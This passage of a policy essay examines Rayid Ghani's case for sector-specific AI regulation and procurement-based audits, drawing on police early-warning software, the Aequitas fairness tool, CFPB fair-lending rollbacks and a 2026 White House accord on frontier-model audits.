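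The case for licensing is strongest for general-purpose models, which one company builds and others adapt to many uses. If such a model often misunderstands Spanish, the fault could turn up in a hospital, a bank and a housing agency. Three regulators would each have to find it, while a licensing body could find it once. A criminal might also use the model to break into computers. Outcome rules like Ghani's wouldn't apply, because nobody would be making an AI-assisted decision about a borrower or a patient, and it isn't clear which of his seven regulators would be responsible.

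In his 2023 written testimony, Ghani called a complete framework for all uses of AI "likely to be an unrealistic proposal", because the same system can help in one place and do harm in another. He was discussing purchasing, but the point applies to licenses too. A license can't establish that a bank's software treats that bank's borrowers fairly, so someone still has to check, although checking doesn't address criminal use of AI.

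Ghani could also reply in another way, though he hasn't. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that no test before release can anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet, and that regulators should rely on continuous evaluation in the real world. That fits well with Ghani's demand for monitoring, but it shows only that a license isn't enough. A test before release can still show that a model is good at breaking into computers, whatever people later use it for.

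It would probably be best to have both a body that tests models for dangerous abilities and separate regulators for each policy area. The testing body could leave lending to the CFPB, for example. Ghani objected in 2020 to one AI agency "across policy areas". His testimony doesn't rule out this arrangement, but he hasn't proposed it.

A dedicated agency with wider powers could pool scarce experts and cover fields that have no regulator, and it might also move faster. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* argues that detailed government commands suited slower industries and that regulators now need to be more agile. Ghani could answer that rules about outcomes stay useful as technology changes, since a gap in loan refusals is the same whichever software caused it. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the health privacy law, which predates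 most medical AI and still governs how it handles patients' data. HIPAA shows that an old sector law can apply to new technology, but it protects data and doesn't test whether patients get better care. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, likewise argues against treating AI as needing an entirely new policy vocabulary.

### The regulators in late 2026

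The agencies that Ghani wanted to expand have mostly scaled back instead. HousingWire reported that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal to drop the effects test. The agency left the proposal largely unchanged, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The bureau argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorize such a test. According to NCLC, the old regulation had relied on the Act's legislative history as evidence of what Congress intended. This shows a weakness in Ghani's plan, which asked agencies to rewrite their regulations, because a later administration can rewrite them again. Removing an outcome standard written into the law would take another act of Congress.

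KPMG (2026) reported that the bureau has also narrowed its rule on collecting data about small-business lending, with the stated aim of making the rule simpler and the data better. Ghani had wanted regulators to collect more data. The government has also revoked 2023 guidance that lenders should check their underwriting models for bias, and the work has stopped at a "downsized" CFPB, according to Brookings' *Recommendations for responsible use of AI in financial services*.

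Dividing the work among many agencies didn't protect it from reversal. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven of them jointly withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit programs. A single AI agency would probably have been no safer, since a president could redirect it too.

Courts may yet restore the federal test. The October lawsuit was the second against the CFPB's rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators have passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement. State agencies are sector regulators too, and they could adopt Ghani's approach without waiting for federal action. But a bank that lends across the country would then have to meet different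 standards in different states. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* already calls this "a compliance minefield".

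## What should be audited, and how can purchasing enforce it?

A government that buys an AI system can set conditions in the contract without waiting for a regulator to act. That matters most for bodies such as police departments, which none of Ghani's seven regulators supervises. He thinks governments often waste this opportunity. His example is early intervention systems, software that flags police officers who may be about to use unjustified force so that the department can offer them training or counseling first. Ghani told the Senate hearing that the requests for proposals he had seen for these systems covered uptime and whether people could log in, but not whether the software reduced police shootings. He thinks buyers concentrate on things like uptime because they are easy to measure.

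### Four things to audit

Near the end of that hearing, Peters asked how the government should audit its AI systems and whether it should plan for audits when it buys them. Ghani said it should. He announced three stages of audit and then counted four pieces, because he had split the last stage, the audit of a system in use, into how people respond to the system and what happens as a result. He didn't match the audits to his five steps, but they line up roughly like this:

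| What to audit | Related steps | A question about the police system |
|---|---|---|
| The values it should serve | 1. Define the goals | Which kinds of misconduct does the department most want to prevent? |
| How developers built it | 2. Turn the goals into technical requirements; 3. Build and document the system | Does it predict that misconduct, and for which officers does it fail? |
| How people use it | 4. Run a trial; 5. Keep monitoring | What do supervisors do when it flags an officer? |
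| The results | 4. Run a trial; 5. Keep monitoring | Do unjustified shootings fall? |

Ghani's group built one of these systems for a police department in a large US city. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper Ghani co-wrote, describes adverse events between police and the public as ranging from deadly use of a weapon to a lack of courtesy toward a victim's family. The audit of values would examine whether those events belong in the same category. If a department recorded 95 complaints of rudeness and five cases of unjustified force in a year, software that predicted all of the complaints and none of the force would be right about 95 percent of the events but useless for preventing unjustified force.

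An auditor can also uncover values that nobody wrote down by running the earlier loan calculation backward. A lender that refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 10 percent is acting as if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good borrower. The auditor can ask whether the lender intended that ratio. This doesn't work when the cutoff only reflects a budget, as in the police department, which could afford to help 10 percent of its officers.

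The audit of construction is the technical one. The police model used 15 years of records. It flagged 10 to 15 percent more high-risk officers than the department's existing system, and its false positive rate was 40 percent lower. But its flags were more often wrong for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for Black officers.

The department piloted the model in 2016 and put it into use in November 2017. From then on, the results also depended on supervisors. A supervisor might ignore the list, or might hold a flag against an officer and pass them over for promotion. A flag meant to get the officer help would then become a punishment, which makes false positives more serious under the Fairness Tree. An auditor couldn't detect any of this from the model's scores and would have to compare the list with what supervisors did.

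Saleiro and colleagues reported how well the model picked out officers, but not whether shootings fell afterward, which is the test Ghani later wanted buyers to set. That test is hard for one city to run. If a department averages four unjustified shootings a year, it will have two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance alone. An auditor would need data from several departments or many years, or a more common outcome to count, such as all uses of force.

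### Why use the contract?

Developers make hundreds or even thousands of design choices that determine how a system behaves, and an agency has the most influence over those choices before it picks a vendor. Peters said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Roberts, the former Defense Department acquisition head, told the Senate hearing that buyers could do the most good by making responsible use one of the grounds for choosing the winning bid and by making test results a measure of whether the vendor has delivered. He also warned that once a contract is signed, teams tend to focus on whether the tool works and neglect the plans for responsible use.

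Ghani wants each purchase to be for a specific use. Another witness, Devaki Raj, who co-founded the AI company CrowdAI, gave a good example of why. Her company built a model to find remote airstrips that drug traffickers use in South America. It found every airstrip, but it also flagged so many dirt roads that it got in the analysts' way. The model would have met the terms of a contract that specified only the share of airstrips found.

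In his written testimony, Ghani listed nine kinds of information that the buyer should have while evaluating the software. The vendor would explain what the developers optimized the system for, how they tested it, whom it works for and whom it fails, and how long any trials lasted and whether its effectiveness changed over time. The vendor would also describe the risks, its plans for improvement, and how the system can provide reasons to people who want to challenge a decision. The other two items are the extra data needed to measure equity and a way to compare the system with the existing human process. The vendor can't supply these two alone, since only the police department knows how its supervisors currently choose whom to counsel.

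These questions make up much of the 80 percent of requirements that Ghani thinks agencies could share, though he gave no data for that figure. The rest includes choices such as whether a service should mainly improve lives or save money, and who decides when it can't do both.

Comparing a model with the existing process can change how its results look. Saleiro and colleagues also described a list of 150 people likely to return to the criminal justice system, in a project that appears to be the Los Angeles one. The model was right for 73 percent of them. The city's own method, which relied on how often people had been through the system, was right for 43 percent, and choosing at random would have been right for 4.4 percent. Without those comparisons, 73 percent may sound poor for a decision about someone's life.

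Ghani also wants systems to have expiry dates and a process for renewal. Raj's company had mapped wildfires well in the forests of northern California, but had to retrain its models when the fires shifted to urban areas farther south. An expiry date has little effect if a department has signed a ten-year contract or can't export its data to another system, because it will probably renew regardless of what an audit finds. Ghani listed unnecessarily long contracts and trapped data among common purchasing mistakes.

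He would start each project with a phase in which developers, the staff who will use the system and the people it affects work out its goals together. For the police system, that group should include both residents and officers. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to define the problem before seeking a vendor, because the vendor would already have the job when the group set the goals. It also conflicts with how government buyers work, since Roberts said they learn to plan a project completely before inviting bids. An agency could address both problems by buying the first phase separately and then deciding whether to continue. Roberts said federal rules already let agencies buy in stages through modular contracting, but that agencies underuse it.

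The documents on Ghani's 2023 list go to the buyer, unlike those he asked for in 2020, but an agency could also require publication in the contract. Otherwise, residents who want to know whom the police software fails will have to rely on the department that bought it.

### Disclosure and recourse

Publishing documents about a system doesn't tell a particular person that it affected them. Senator Blumenthal said that private insurers, which cover people eligible for Medicare through Medicare Advantage, were using AI in decisions to deny coverage, often without the patient's knowledge. Ghani supported a duty to disclose this and pointed out that a person may be dealing with a human who relies on AI. A rule that only required chatbots to identify themselves would miss most of the systems he builds.

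Ghani's model for recourse is the adverse action notice in lending. He said the bank must also let you change the characteristics that counted against you and then give you the loan, though the notice doesn't promise a later loan. This model suits a borrower who can pay down a credit card better than a patient refused because of age or because the insurer has the wrong diagnosis on file. Those patients need someone with the authority to review the decision and overturn it.

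Ghani called procurement "the perfect vehicle to force that". An agency could require vendors to give a reason for each decision, and could assign its own staff to hear appeals.

### What Aequitas can check

In May 2018, Ghani's group released Aequitas, a free auditing tool for policymakers as well as programmers. The group wanted agencies to run it before accepting a system and periodically afterward. The user uploads a system's predictions, what actually happened, and the group each person belongs to. Aequitas calculates several error rates for each group and divides each one by the same rate for a reference group. The user chooses the reference group and sets a limit on how far apart the groups may be. With a limit of 0.8, each ratio has to fall between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

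For the list of 150 people, Saleiro and colleagues looked mainly at the false omission rate, the share of people left off the list who did return. It was 3.5 percent for white people, 4.4 percent for Hispanic people and 5.6 percent for Black people. The ratios to the white rate are 1.26 and 1.6, so both would fail a limit of 0.8, which allows ratios up to 1.25, though the first only just. The Los Angeles paper two years later compared recall instead and found the shortfall among Hispanic people. The two papers may not have used the same model, but the choice of measure can affect which group seems to need a correction.

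The 2018 paper covered a third project, at a clinic that wanted to keep HIV patients in care. Saleiro and colleagues concluded that many of their models were biased but that the methods policymakers already used were mostly much more biased. The clinic's figures only partly support this. Among patients the model didn't flag, 8.9 percent of men and 5.7 percent of women dropped out of care. Under rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgment, the figures were 10 percent and 6.4 percent. The model missed fewer people of both sexes, but the men's rate was about 1.6 times the women's under both methods. The racial gap did narrow. White patients' rate was 1.4 times Black patients' under the rules and 1.2 times under the model.

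Aequitas compares predictions with records, so it can't detect what the records leave out. If people in one neighborhood rarely file complaints, officers who mistreat them will look safe, and software that rates those officers as safe will look accurate. Aequitas also can't show whether the department chose the right goal, whether supervisors acted on the list, or whether counseling changed anyone's behavior. It helps audit how developers built a system, but the rest of Ghani's audits need other evidence.

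### Who checks the buyer?

Senator Rand Paul told the Senate hearing that he had nothing against contract terms and transparency, but he doubted they would solve much when senators couldn't agree on what the First Amendment means. He was thinking of federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. Ghani didn't respond to this serious objection. An audit of values can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it, and in a purchase, the buyer chooses the values. If an agency wanted software to find and suppress lawful criticism, a vendor could document it fully and show that it did what the agency intended.

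Paul also complained that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wouldn't give him even unclassified documents. Vendor documents that go only to the buyer wouldn't help him. Publishing them would help more, though it would still be up to courts and legislators to stop an agency from buying such a system.

The values a government enforces through its contracts can vary widely, as the federal government's own plans show. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's July 2025 plan included a requirement that the advanced "frontier" models the government buys reflect "objective truth" and not ideological bias. Ghani also wants to use purchasing to enforce requirements, but for a different purpose, and he would set them for a particular use rather than for a model in general. An auditor can count police shootings, but it is much harder to say how to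 test a general-purpose model for objective truth.

Senator Hassan's plan for central vetting of AI products, modeled on the FedRAMP program for cloud services, would still leave buyers with much to check. A central office could test security and confirm that a vendor's documents are complete, but it couldn't tell whether a product prevents shootings in a particular city. Buyers might also treat central approval as a substitute for their own trial. Roberts said security approvals of this kind had already caused difficulties for his projects.

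Auditors also need access. Kearns told the House hearing that testing a system from the outside can reveal a lot, but that seeing the code is always better. Even the model's code may not be enough. He cited studies of Google advertising in which women saw fewer ads for science and technology, sometimes because other advertisers had outbid the science advertisers to reach them. An auditor who examined only Google's prediction model might have found nothing wrong, while one who saw only the ads would have found the gap but not its cause.

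An independent audit is harder to arrange, and Ghani told the senators little about who should do the auditing. In 2020 he proposed that regulators do it. In 2023 he wanted procurement teams to develop the audit process, but a team that recommended a system has a reason not to find fault with it. An auditor paid by the vendor has a similar conflict of interest. The research center behind Aequitas audited models it had built itself, which is fine for demonstrating a tool but isn't an independent check.

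Foster compared AI audits to financial ones, in which accountants check a company's books against generally accepted principles. Buyers of AI have no equivalent principles for equitable outcomes, so an auditor could choose whichever measure makes the client look best. An agency could reduce this risk by naming the measures in the contract before anyone sees the results and having a different agency choose and pay the auditor.

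### Audits under the White House accord

In September 2026, six AI companies accepted outside audits with a different purpose when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended. This includes monitoring risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks these controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

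The accord's auditors will therefore examine how a company controls its models, while Ghani's would examine what happens to people when an agency or a bank uses one. As with licensing, neither kind of audit is a good substitute for the other.

The accord is also weaker than a contract. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, so an auditor could start work before it has a standard to test against. A government customer could address some of this by requiring a completion date and a public report in its own contract, and withholding payment until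 the auditor delivers.
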